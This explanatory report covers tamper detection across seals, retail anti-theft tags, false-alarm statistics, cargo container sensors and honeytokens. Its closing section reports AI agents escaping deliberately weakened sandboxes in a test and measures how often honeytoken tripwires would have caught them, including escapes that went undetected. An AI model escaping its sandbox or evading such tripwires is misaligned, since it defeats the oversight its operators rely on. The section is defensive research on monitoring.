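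Misses may also not be independent. A state would probably perfect one attack and use it everywhere, and if the usual inspection cannot detect that attack, it will miss it on every device. Examining a few devices in a laboratory could then reveal more than a quick look at thousands, since the Los Alamos team judged that closer examination could have exposed most of its defeats. Cankaya similarly says that technicians should be able to swap out the plan's optical parts at a moment's notice and take them away for destructive examination.

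The adversary's need for secrecy helps inspectors, because a state that wants to cheat while staying in an agreement has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya argues that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. But the penalty depends on how other governments respond, and Johnston and Maerli's examples of Iraq and North Korea suggest that the response may be slow and uncertain.

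Inspectors would also need to find out what caused an alarm, since a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software error or a random fault in a chip's memory. Cankaya warns that false alarms would soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but that a cheat could blame a malfunction if they accepted every excuse. The plan calls for tests to learn which false alarms are typical and for an agreed procedure to attribute each case to error or malice, but it leaves the details of that procedure open.

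### What exists so far

Proposals for AI hardware are at a much earlier stage than nuclear seals. The IAEA has decades of practice, thousands of inspections and a formal approval process. No tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators or their monitoring equipment appears to have been tested against skilled attackers in published work, so there are no results yet to compare with those for the 244 seals from Los Alamos.

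Some components are already available. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, for example, but not where a hostile government owns the building. Cankaya presents the overall plan as a draft for experts to criticise, and asks for attacks on it, first on paper and later on a prototype.

Cankaya lists enclosures that technicians could add to existing servers among the open research questions. The enclosures would have to show tampering, suit mass production and be quick to install, and the whole monitoring system should ideally cost less than 1% of the hardware it monitors. Existing shielded rooms for secret information meet a stricter standard against leaks, but manufacturers make some of the rooms' parts, such as power filters, in small numbers and largely by hand.

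Experience in nuclear arms control suggests that the electronics inside the enclosure may also be hard to trust. Researchers in that field have spent about three decades trying to build devices that two rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

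## Store trials of anti-theft tags

Treaty inspectors seldom find out how much tampering they have missed, but retailers can count missing stock. They have used these counts to judge anti-theft tags, usually by fitting tags in some stores and comparing losses there with losses in other stores. Unlike the Los Alamos testers, retailers care little whether a skilled thief can beat a tag, as long as the tags reduce losses by more than they cost.

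### Alarm tags and ink tags

The trials cover two kinds of tag. An electronic tag sets off an alarm when it passes the gates at the store exit, unless a cashier has removed it or switched it off. Some are "hard" tags, pieces of plastic pinned to the goods. Others are "soft" tags, thin labels or strips that a manufacturer can sew into a garment or hide inside packaging. An electronic tag is closer to an alarm than to a seal, because staff have to respond before the customer gets away.

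An ink tag needs no electronics. It holds small containers of dye that break and stain the garment if someone forces the tag. DiLonardo and Clarke (1996), in *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting*, call this "benefit denial", because a thief who gets away can neither wear nor sell the garment. Like a broken seal, the stain is lasting evidence of tampering, but it also denies the thief the benefit even if no employee sees it.

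Electronic tags are supposed to work mainly by making thieves more likely to be caught, or at least afraid of being caught. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* (Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues, 2017) found this explanation in 25 of the 50 studies it reviewed, but none of the 50 had measured whether it was right.

### Losses are not all theft

Most trials measure "shrinkage", the gap between the stock a shop should have and the stock it counts. Shrinkage includes theft by customers and staff, but also pricing mistakes, miscounted deliveries and damaged goods.

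Bamfield (1994), in *Electronic Article Surveillance*, breaks down shrinkage at a British discount chain, which he calls Clothesco. Its managers attributed 20% to 25% of shrinkage to error and waste, and thought customers were responsible for about 70% of the theft. On those estimates, shoplifting made up 53% to 56% of shrinkage, so a tag that stopped every shoplifter would have cut the chain's recorded losses by little more than half.

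Measuring theft directly takes much more work. In a trial in British electrical shops, Farrington and colleagues (1993) had the goods on display counted every day and treated a missing item as stolen unless it had been sold, used, damaged or moved. Only one other trial in the review, by Hayes and Blackwood, measured theft itself.

### Eight trials with numbers

Of the 50 studies in the review, eight reported figures on whether tags reduced losses.

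| Goods, country and year | Change tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods, UK, 1993 | Electronic tags in 2 stores | 1 store with no new measures | Significant fall in theft |
| Clothing and other goods, UK, 1994 | Hard tags and exit guards in 4 stores | 1 store | Losses down 28.3% |
| Women's clothing, US, 1996 | Ink tags replacing electronic tags in 4 stores | The same stores a year earlier | Losses down 42% |
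| Grooming products, US, 2006 | Concealed electronic tags in 13 stores | 8 stores | No significant difference |
| Clothing, US, 2010 | Soft tags replacing hard tags in 355 stores | 540 stores | Losses up 251%, against 33% |
| Jeans, US, 2011 | A new electronic tag, red or beige, in 3 stores | 3 stores with other electronic tags | Losses down 42% with red, up 252% with beige |
| CDs, UK, 2015 | Soft tags replacing hard cases in 20 stores | The period before the change | Losses up 134% |
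| Meat, UK, 2015 | Soft tags, number of stores not stated | Similar untagged goods in the same stores | Losses down 52.6% |

Sidebottom and colleagues counted five of the eight trials as positive, including the jeans trial, based on its red tags. They judged the trials too different to combine into an average. That count is a poor substitute for an average, because in four of the trials the new tags replaced some other protection, so losses could rise even if the new tags were better than no protection.

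The College of Policing's *Retail tagging to prevent shop theft*, a summary for British police forces based on the same review, states that tagging has had no statistically significant effect on theft overall. The reviewers did not pool the results, so there is no overall estimate to test, and it would be more accurate to call the average effect unknown. The summary also concludes that tagging goods is better than leaving them untagged.

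The reviewers rated all eight trials as having at least a medium risk of selection bias, meaning that the stores with tags may have differed from the others to begin with. Retailers also tend to install tags when a store's losses are unusually high, and some of those losses would probably have fallen anyway. Only Hayes and Blackwood dealt with this second problem well enough for the reviewers to rate the risk as low.

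### Trials in which losses fell

The largest reductions in theft came from the British electrical shops, with falls of 76% and 93% in the two stores with tags, according to an evidence review for retailers by ECR (2016), an industry group. ECR also reports that the effect lasted better than that of security guards or a redesigned shop floor. But the trial's researchers measured theft for only one week before the change and at most six weeks after it. According to Bamfield, losses can drop quickly when a shop installs tags, then rise again as thieves learn to get round them, usually within three months. A six-week trial would end before losses rose again.

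Bamfield's own figures cover six months at Clothesco, a retailer with 20 stores, high losses and a serious problem with violence. An earlier electronic system had achieved little. In 1993 Clothesco leased a better one for four stores and put a guard at the exit of each. Shrinkage in the four stores fell by a sales-weighted average of 28.3% compared with the same months a year before, while it rose slightly in a similar store without the system.

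Results varied widely around the average. Losses fell by 40% or more in two of the stores and by 22% in a third. They rose in the fourth, where tags at the exit evidently did not stop theft by staff, and police later arrested four employees for organised theft.

Bamfield's trial introduced tags and guards at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. Managers had also bid for the system, and the two stores with the best results had two of the company's best managers. Bamfield expected the gains to shrink as the chain extended the system to less enthusiastic branches. Theft of untagged goods such as socks rose to an average of 15% of stock in the stores with tags, so some thieves seem to have switched targets.

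DiLonardo and Clarke report two small studies of ink tags in a US chain of more than 1,000 women's clothing stores. Sidebottom and colleagues list the result as a 42% reduction in 14 stores, but this combines figures from both studies. The 14 stores were new branches that opened with ink tags. Their losses averaged 1.49% of sales, 14% below the chain's average of 1.74%, but new stores may have lower losses for other reasons.

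The 42% comes from four other stores, which had high losses despite their electronic tags. A year after they changed to ink tags, annual losses had fallen from $191,500 to $111,600. The fall ranged from about 14% in one store to 55% in another. These stores had no comparison group, and managers also started weekly tag counts when the ink tags were introduced, which may have made staff more careful. DiLonardo and Clarke saw signs that the tags were becoming slightly less effective after five years of use, possibly because shoplifters had learned to deal with them. At Clothesco, the one store that had tried ink tags saw little effect on its losses.

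*Defining and measuring the economic benefit of electronic article surveillance* (DiLonardo, 1996) describes a US department store that had reduced losses in its tagged departments to 1.4% of sales, so managers decided it no longer needed the system. In early 1980 they removed the tags but left the gates at the exits as a deterrent. By 1982 losses had reached 7.7%. Managers brought the tags back, and the next year losses were 2.9%.

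Coincidence is a less likely explanation when losses rise after a store removes its tags and fall after it restores them. The gates alone did not keep thieves away for long. Still, this is a single store, which DiLonardo chose from more than 30 analyses, most of them unpublished. He conducted them while working for Sensormatic, the largest maker of electronic tags, and had designed the measurement programme partly to stimulate sales. He concluded from these analyses that tags reduce theft and total losses by 35% to 75%. In another of his examples, however, losses in the tagged departments fell by only about 17% over five years, while losses in the same departments of stores without tags rose by 30%.

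### Trials with no benefit or higher losses

Sidebottom and colleagues consider Hayes and Blackwood (2006) arguably the most robust of the eight trials. Manufacturers hid electronic tags inside grooming products, and Hayes and Blackwood compared 13 US stores with 8 others for four weeks before the change and ten weeks after. They found no significant difference in losses, sales or product availability.

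The tags were out of sight, so only the gates could warn a thief. According to ECR, the alarm went off 3,732 times, staff approached the customer in 18% of cases, and nobody identified a theft. Some of the alarms may have been real thefts, because staff let more than 3,000 of them pass without approaching anyone, and when they did stop a customer, they usually didn't compare the goods with the receipt. The trial is good evidence that hidden tags achieve little in stores that ignore the alarm, but it does not show what they would do in a store that responds.

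Beck and Palmer (2010) studied a much larger change, in which a US clothing retailer replaced hard tags with soft ones, sewn in by the manufacturer, in the 355 stores of one of its brands. Losses there rose by 251%, compared with 33% in 540 stores that kept the hard tags. Staff blamed the loss of a visible deterrent, and also thought the new tags were easier to remove. As alarms became more frequent, staff increasingly waved customers through.

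The retailer went back to hard tags, and six months later, according to ECR, losses in the trial stores were 14% below those in the other stores, close to where they had started. As in DiLonardo's department store, the reversal strengthens the case that the tags reduced losses. The size of the effect is less certain because the figures conflict. ECR puts losses in the trial stores at 53% above the comparison group's at their worst. Since they started about 14% below, their losses relative to that group rose to about 1.8 times the starting level, whereas the rises of 251% and 33% imply about 2.6 times. The stores also belonged to different brands, and Beck and Palmer did no statistical tests.

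A British supermarket replaced hard CD cases with soft tags and regarded the trial as a success. Losses more than doubled over eight weeks, but CD sales grew by 24.7%, compared with 6.3% in 60 stores that made no change. Staff also found the tags quicker to handle. Testing the tag's resistance to thieves could not have predicted that the extra profit would outweigh the extra theft.

### Visible tags and opportunists

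Four of the five positive trials used conspicuous tags. The fifth used soft tags on meat, and its result is hard to assess because the supermarket compared the tagged meat with untagged products in the same store. If thieves switched to the untagged products, the tags would look more effective than they were. Sidebottom and colleagues conclude cautiously that more visible tags tend to go with larger reductions in losses.

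Most of these trials can't separate the effect of visibility from other differences between tags, since a hard tag is usually harder to remove as well as easier to see. The jeans trial comes closest to isolating visibility, because it tested one new tag in two colours. Losses fell by 42% and sales rose by 18% with the red version, while losses rose by 252% and sales fell by 7% with the beige version. But only three stores had the new tags, and the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias on all four of their measures.

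A randomised trial of protective boxes for razor blades, reported by Hayes, Johns and colleagues (2011) in *Evaluating the Effects of Protective Keeper Boxes on Hot Product Loss*, gives some further support. The boxes are conspicuous and often contain an electronic tag. ECR reports that five stores were assigned to use them and five to go without, and that losses were 53% lower with the boxes. A box also encloses the product, so it is partly a lock, and the trial can't show how much of the reduction came from the box's visibility.

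Visible tags probably deter opportunists, who steal when they get the chance, more than professionals, who plan their thefts and resell the goods. According to an American trade body's figures cited by Bamfield, electronic tags deter 75% of "daily shoppers" but only 10% of professional thieves. Gill and colleagues interviewed professionals, 55% of whom said that tags never deterred them. Among 1,358 shoplifters caught by stores, Hayes found that only 2% named tags as a deterrent.

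Interviews with thieves probably understate how well tags deter theft, because a shopper who saw a tag and put the item back would not be in a sample of people caught stealing. The interviews are better evidence about people who steal despite the tags.

Shops gain more from deterring opportunists if opportunists commit more of the theft, but ECR found their share almost impossible to establish. Opportunists do seem to be numerous. When Buckle and Farrington followed 503 randomly chosen shoppers around a store in Peterborough, England, for about seven minutes each, 1.8% stole something and nobody caught them. In a later American study, 8.5% of shoppers stole something.

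This kind of deterrence can reduce losses even though experienced thieves know how to beat the tag, because most shoppers never try. A fall in losses is therefore weak evidence of whether the tag would catch someone who did try, since the whole reduction may come from people who left the goods on the shelf.

Some security specialists recommend hidden tags to catch professional thieves, reasoning that thieves who don't know about a tag will set off the alarm. That can only work if someone stops them at the door. One British retailer told Sidebottom and colleagues that the police often took more than an hour to collect a suspect, which left at least two employees guarding a possibly violent person. The retailer had stopped detaining people except in extreme cases.

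### Alarms that nobody answers

Most shop alarms are false. A cashier may fail to remove or switch off a tag, or a customer may arrive with a live tag on something bought elsewhere. Pushchairs, balloons and wheelchairs can also set off the gates. ECR cites a 1994 case study by Handford in which 93% of alarms were false. *The Future of EAS*, a 2020 article for retailers by Peacock, gives a British figure of 96%. Even gates that work well can produce percentages this high where few people steal.

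When a cashier leaves a tag active and it sets off the gate, the tag and gate are working as designed, and the error was made at the till. Peacock describes an American home-improvement retailer that halved its alarms not caused by theft by buying better equipment for deactivating tags.

The customers in these cases have paid for their goods, and some resent being suspected. *Alarm bells are ringing in the High Street*, in The Retail Bulletin, reports consumer research in which 57% of shoppers said false alarms had embarrassed them. Staff who have to confront such customers all day have good reason to stop.

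A few false alarms may do no harm. Clothesco's new system produced about four a day in each store, for example when a customer took a garment to the door to see its colour in daylight. Bamfield thought these alarms kept the guard alert and reminded other customers that the system worked. But the guard's whole job was to respond to alarms, whereas most shops leave this to employees who are busy with other work.

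Peacock quotes audits by Hayes and Blackwood at 320 American food, drug and general retailers, which measured several of the steps between a tag and a response:

- only 60% of the gates could read a product with a soft tag inside;
- in 91% of the stores, nobody acknowledged the alarm in any way;
- where somebody did, only 5% of the responses were meaningful, such as checking a receipt.

Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.27% chance that anyone would properly question a person leaving with a tagged item. Peacock puts it as fewer than three times in 1,000 thefts. The calculation assumes that the rates are independent, but a shop that neglects its gates may also neglect its alarms. Even so, it shows that more protection is lost through poor responses to alarms than through faulty gates. Perfect gates would raise the chance only to 0.45%, while a meaningful response to every alarm would raise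 it to 60% with the gates as they were.

### What retailers keep private

The audits tested whether gates and staff worked as intended. They did not test whether a determined person could defeat the tags, and there is little public evidence on that. Neither Sidebottom and colleagues nor ECR describes a study in which trained testers tried to defeat a range of retail tags and recorded the time and cost, as the Los Alamos team did with seals. The reviewers mention several accounts of thieves who removed tags easily, but these don't show how often such attempts succeed.

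Retailers run their own trials, and ECR suspects that hundreds or even thousands remain unpublished because controlling losses is a commercial advantage. Companies that gave reports to Sidebottom and colleagues insisted on anonymity and would not let them share the documents. The published trials may therefore be unrepresentative, but the direction of the bias is unclear, because a tag maker has reason to publicise a success while a retailer may prefer to keep one from its competitors.

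Published store trials from 2020 to 2026 are hard to find. The College of Policing's summary still relies on the 2017 review, and none of the trials in that review followed stores for more than 12 months after the change. The trials also took place before self-service checkouts became as common as they are now. Where customers scan their own goods, there may be no cashier to switch off a tag. Peacock advises retailers to find out how many of their false alarms start at these checkouts.

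Some retailers use radio-frequency identification tags, which identify each item as it leaves the store. According to RFID Journal's *Study Finds Shrinkage at Crisis Level for Many Retailers*, Macy's, an American department-store chain, began installing exits that read these tags in 2016 and now links each recorded loss to the video from that moment. As with a seal, someone can examine the record later, but it includes only items whose tags still work when they reach the exit.

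## Sensitivity, false alarms and rare tampering

Most alarms at shop exits are false, partly because few of the people walking out have stolen anything. Any detector has this problem when what it detects is rare. A more sensitive detector catches more tampering but also raises more false alarms, which can soon outnumber the real ones.

### Setting a threshold

Evidence of tampering is usually ambiguous. A scratch on a seal may come from a tool or from a rough journey, so an inspector or a device needs a threshold for how suspicious a seal must look to trigger an alarm. Suppose a device combines its measurements into a single score. Untouched seals score 0 on average and tampered seals score 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

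| Alarm if the score is above | Tampered seals missed | Untouched seals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the device needs a better measurement. If tampered seals scored 4 on average, a threshold of 2 would miss about 2% of them and flag about 2% of the untouched ones. Johnston and Garcia sketch the same trade-off for seal inspectors, without measured rates.

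A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. A detector that flags nothing is at the bottom left, and one that flags everything is at the top right. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. A useful detector's curve lies above the diagonal, and the closer it comes to the top left corner, the better the detector.

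The people in Sneden's test of repaired packages did little better than guessing. Their detection rate was only about 7 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, whether or not "don't know" counts as an alarm, so asking them to be more or less suspicious would hardly have helped.

### A million inspections

Suppose inspectors check 1,000,000 items, and someone has tampered with 100 of them. The base rate, *p*, is then 1 in 10,000. If the check catches 95% of the tampered items and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 untouched ones, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

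An adversary who knows the device may escape detection much more often than the tampering used to test it did. The second column of figures shows the results if such an adversary reduces the detection rate to 5%. The false-alarm rate stays the same because it depends only on the untouched items.

| | 95% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 95 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
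| Share of alarms that are real | 0.94% | 0.05% |
| Tampered items that pass | 95 fewer than 100, or 5 | 95 |

The owner would probably not notice the change, because the total number of alarms falls only from 10,094 to 10,004. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 between batches of a million by chance alone.

A pass also becomes almost uninformative at 5% detection. An item that passes then has about a 1 in 10,400 chance of having been tampered with, barely lower than before the check, compared with about 1 in 198,000 at 95% detection. In both cases nearly every item that passes is untouched, so a check that has stopped working can still appear reliable.

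### The same problem in computer security

People often judge an alarm by how accurately it detects an event and forget how rare the event is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in.

Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave 10 records each, so 1 record in 50,000 is evidence of an intrusion. Even if the software detected every one of these, only 2% of its alarms would be real if it also flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000.

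With the stricter false-alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limit how effective intrusion-detection software can be. This holds for moderate differences in detection, but if an adversary reduced detection to 7%, only about 12% of alarms would be real and 93% of the evidence would go unflagged.

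Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Software that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best programs that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. Several systems fell so far short that only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real.

In the largest of these tests, run for the US military research agency DARPA, detection fell sharply for previously unseen attacks. The programs' false-alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the innocent traffic had not changed.

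The base rate in this example is an assumption, and the tests are from the 1990s, but the calculation does not depend on their age. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

An alarm can be worth answering even if it is probably false, because ignoring real tampering can cause a greater loss than responding to a false alarm. The owner should respond when the probability of tampering times the loss from missing it is greater than the probability of no tampering times the loss from answering a false alarm.

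By Bayes' theorem, the odds of tampering after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *L*. This ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears on tampered items than on untouched ones. Rearranging gives the rule for raising an alarm:

*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for *L* is 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10. In the example of a million inspections, an alarm appears on 95% of tampered items and 1% of untouched ones, so *L* is 95. This is above the threshold, so every alarm is worth answering even though over 99% are false. If the adversary reduces detection to 5%, *L* falls to 5, which is below the threshold, and ignoring the alarms would be better.

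The result depends heavily on how serious a missed tampering is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally serious, as Johnston and Garcia think they roughly are for most seals, the threshold is 9,999. To meet it, a check that detects 95% of tampering must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 untouched items.

A second check can reduce the work of responding to alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms from the first check and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then real, but the two checks miss about 10 more tampered items than the first check alone. This assumes that whatever caused the first false alarm does not also cause the second check to confirm it.

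*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks where few users are hackers. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

The owner seldom knows *p* or the costs. Johnston and Garcia point out that success in security means nothing happens, which makes costs and benefits hard to compare. The base rate can also change when adversaries learn how good the check is.

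### Several detectors at once

Combining detectors can catch more tampering, but it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of five detectors catches 50% of tampering and wrongly flags 1% of untouched items. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, so together they catch 96.9%. The chance that at least one flags an untouched item is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

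Each alarm is now weaker evidence of tampering, because the likelihood ratio falls from 50 for a single detector to about 20 for the five together. In a million inspections with 100 tampered items, the five would raise about 97 real alarms and 49,000 false ones.

The owner could instead respond only when at least two of the five detectors go off. Detection would then be 81% and the false-alarm rate about 0.1%, both better than with a single detector. About 8% of alarms would be real, compared with 0.5% for a single detector.

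These gains depend on the detectors missing tampering independently of one another. If all five miss the same tampering, together they catch only the 50% that one would catch, but may still raise nearly five times as many false alarms. An adversary who finds a weakness common to all five could reduce detection to zero. For example, several seals on a container's doors would all miss entry through its other sides.

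False alarms can also have a common cause. If damp or vibration sets off every sensor at once, requiring two sensors to trigger before raising an alarm removes few false alarms. Axelsson lists as an open question how to ensure that combining security measures does not lower overall security. Johnston's objection to the use of six kinds of seal on New Jersey's voting machines was a practical example of this concern.

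### Cargo container security devices

The US government ran into these problems when it tried to replace container seals with electronic devices that report when a container is opened. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had concluded from a study begun in 2002 that existing seals did not protect containers well enough. In 2004 it started a "Smart Box" programme to find something better.

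A device from General Electric came closest. FreightWaves' *Smart box tests show low false alarm rates; other problems crop up* reports that the government would accept false alarms on at most 1% of containers. According to the manufacturer, a test by Johns Hopkins University found them on three of 1,000 containers (0.3%), down from 5% a year earlier. Because there were so few alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Another 4% of the devices had clock problems.

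The result did not last. FreightWaves' *DHS presses forward on container security device* describes customs officials who had lost enthusiasm for the device because its false alarms made officers spend limited resources checking intact boxes. CBP looked for a commercial device again in December 2007, and again only General Electric's showed potential. *Supply Chain Security* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the device's false-alarm rate was relatively high in later operational tests and that officials expected an "unmanageable workload". General Electric stopped making the device before CBP could test a revised version.

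The shipping industry had complained that it did not know what standard a device would have to meet. *SAFE Port Act* (Koch, 2007), the World Shipping Council's testimony to Congress, listed the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms among many unanswered questions. The department's research directorate did set figures for its own projects, with a 95% chance of detecting an intrusion and a 0.2% combined chance of a false alarm or critical failure.

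The lower figure makes sense given that 9.8 million containers arrived at US ports in fiscal year 2009. The table is based on the assumptions that each container carried a device and that the rates apply to one trip.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (earlier General Electric result) | 490,000 | 1,342 |
| 1% (Smart Box limit) | 98,000 | 268 |
| 0.3% (later General Electric result) | 29,400 | 81 |
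| 0.2% (research requirement, including failures) | 19,600 | 54 |

CBP would probably respond to an alarm by scanning the container with X-rays or gamma rays before anyone went inside. It scanned 4.6% of arriving containers that year, or about 450,000. A device with a 5% false-alarm rate would have more than doubled the number of scans, while one that met the 0.2% requirement would have increased it by about 4%.

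Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, only about 4.5% of alarms would be real if someone had tampered with 1 container in 10,000. By the cost rule, scanning after an alarm would still be worthwhile if a miss cost more than about 21 times as much as a scan. A nuclear weapon would be a far rarer cargo, but missing one would also do incomparably more harm. The rule does not account for capacity, however, and a port with too few scanners cannot scan every container that is worth scanning.

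### What the prototypes achieved

The research directorate spent about $60 million on four container projects from 2004 to 2009. GAO describes laboratory tests of four prototype alarms, two meant to detect entry through any side of a container and two that monitored only the doors.

| Prototype | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| L-3 Communications, all sides | 96% of door openings, at best 10% of wall penetrations | No rate given |
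| SAIC, all sides | Door openings, but not reliably a 3-inch hole | Extensive |
| Georgia Tech, doors only | 100% of door openings in valid tests | False alarms, failures or both in heat-shock, humidity and vibration tests |
| SAIC, doors only | 98% of door openings when empty, 96% when loaded | 0% to 100%, depending on where the cargo was |

All the rates for detecting an opened door in the table meet the 95% requirement, but SAIC's devices failed because ordinary conditions also set them off. SAIC planned to make its door device less sensitive to shifting cargo. A revised version still had a high false-alarm rate in 2010, and testing stopped.

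The tests behind the detection rates measured only whether a device sensed an opening, so the rates do not show how it would perform against a skilled intruder. Separate vulnerability tests of the Georgia Tech device found some weaknesses, including a lack of built-in tamper resistance, but GAO gives no detection rate for those tests.

Showing that a device meets a 0.2% limit also takes many trials. The directorate planned 100 trips for the next stage of testing. Even with no false alarms in 100 trips, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 trips with no false alarms or failures.

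A later device, the Electronic Chain of Custody, had completed nearly 1,500 test runs on trucks and trains by April 2013, according to GAO's follow-up. That is about the right number of runs, but the follow-up does not report how many false alarms occurred.

A sensor can also raise unwanted alarms when it works correctly. Foreign customs officers may need to open a container on its way to the United States, and the device would report this as an intrusion unless they could switch it off. Other alarms might sound at sea or in a foreign port, where no US officer is nearby to respond.

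Meanwhile, the government fell back on mechanical seals. FreightWaves' *Chertoff not ready to require box security devices* quotes a letter in which Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, said electronic devices had not yet proved effective enough in operation. Chertoff also mentioned industry's concerns about cost, logistics and the delays when officers responded to alarms. Since October 2008 the law has required a standard high-security seal on every container shipped to the United States by sea. Magnuson, in *False alarms*, quotes the head of CBP as saying that a device able to detect tampering "still lies just beyond our grasp".

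Five years later, bolt seals were still the only approved option, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2013). The notice said that much better products were on the market but that no standard existed to certify them. It invited companies to test reusable devices with a "low false alarm and failure rate" but gave no figure.

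*DHS Secure Shipping Project* (Barber, 2023), a presentation by a department chemist, still lists smarter, tamper-evident containers among the aims of container security. It also describes a 2019 seizure in Philadelphia of about $1 billion worth of cocaine, which smugglers had loaded onto a ship at sea and hidden with the help of counterfeit seals.

### How false alarms wear down the response

Calculations of detection rates usually assume that someone answers every alarm. People who keep finding nothing tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop checking. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and other plants. He inferred that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false, if not long before.

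The proportion of alarms that are false can matter as much as the number of false alarms. A security officer who receives three alarms a day has time to investigate them all, but may still learn to ignore them if nearly all are false. Axelsson thought this likely even on his small network.

A more sensitive detector can therefore give less protection. Suppose a device catches 90% of tampering and staff properly investigate half of its alarms. Then 45% of tampering leads to a proper investigation. Lowering the device's threshold raises detection to 95%, but with the extra false alarms, staff properly investigate only one alarm in five. Now only 19% of tampering leads to a proper investigation.

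Incentives can make this worse. Answering an alarm takes the guard's time and may annoy a customer or delay a shipment, while the owner suffers most of the harm if the guard misses tampering. The guard may therefore not think an alarm is worth answering even when the owner would.

### Decoys with no legitimate use

A honeytoken avoids much of this problem because it has no ordinary use that could be mistaken for an intrusion. Its false-alarm rate can therefore be extremely low, which makes an alert strong evidence of an intrusion even if many intruders never touch the decoy.

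Suppose a network has a million sessions, 100 of them intrusions. The decoy is touched in 20% of intrusions and in one legitimate session per million. It produces about 20 real alerts and one false one, so about 95% of its alerts are real. The check with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would catch 95 of the intrusions, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

The false-alarm rate in this example is an assumption, and several kinds of legitimate activity can raise it. Paes de Barros warned that a colleague might innocently use a decoy version of a common administrator's tool if they had not been told about it. He recommended leaving the choice of decoys to staff who know the organisation's systems and procedures.

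Security staff can set off their own decoys as well. Miessler, in *Implementing Honeytokens, Honeynets, and Honeytraps With Zero Budget*, expects an organisation's own security tests to be one of the main sources of decoy traffic. He suggests filtering out this traffic but warns that careless filtering could hide real intrusions. Filtering therefore involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold, but with far fewer alerts.

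Automatic processes can also cause false alarms. Symantec suggests placing invented credit-card numbers in a database, so that anyone who steals the whole database also takes the decoys, but a scheduled backup copies them too. Similarly, an AI agent legitimately instructed to search every file could access a decoy. The text of a decoy also has to be unusual enough not to appear by chance in ordinary data.

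A low false-alarm rate does not measure how many intruders a decoy misses. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* reports positive early results from trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, along with a warning that decoys could create a false sense of security. In the example, 80 of the 100 intrusions never touch the decoy, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance that a session was an intrusion only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,500.

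## Tests and incidents involving decoy tripwires for AI agents

The share of intruders who touch a decoy was only an assumption in these calculations. Researchers have begun to measure it for AI agents, mostly in the second half of 2026, but their tests concern three different uses of decoys, and a good result for one use is little evidence about the others. A company can set decoys to catch its own agents when they stray. The owner of a network can set them against agents sent by someone else. A developer can stage a tempting situation to find out how a model behaves.

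### A replay of recorded escapes

Anthropic studied the first use in its December 2026 work on honeytokens. For the main measurement, its researchers replayed session records from Siren, an earlier test in which Claude models had worked in deliberately weakened sandboxes. They checked how often a honeytoken would have appeared in what the model was reading, causing the filter to block the agent's request. Pogorelec reports that this blocking would have interrupted 93% of the recorded escapes.

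| Outcome in the replay | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No recorded escape | 459 |
| Escape, and the filter would have blocked a request | 1,209 |
| Escape, and the filter would not have blocked any request | 85 |
| Total | 1,753 |

In 11 of the 1,209 cases, the block would have come too late to keep the model from seeing a secret.

With 1,294 escapes, the result would vary only slightly by chance, between about 92% and 95%. But the sessions used only 26 sandbox environments, and agents that escape from the same sandbox probably do similar things once outside. The result could therefore differ more in a new environment than this range suggests.

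The researchers also used a tripwire, placed outside the sandbox, to count escapes. Any session in which an agent got out without setting it off would be among the 459 with no recorded escape. The 93% is therefore the share of detected escapes that honeytokens would also have caught. If 100 of the 459 sessions contained escapes that both the tripwire and the honeytokens missed, the true share would be 87%.

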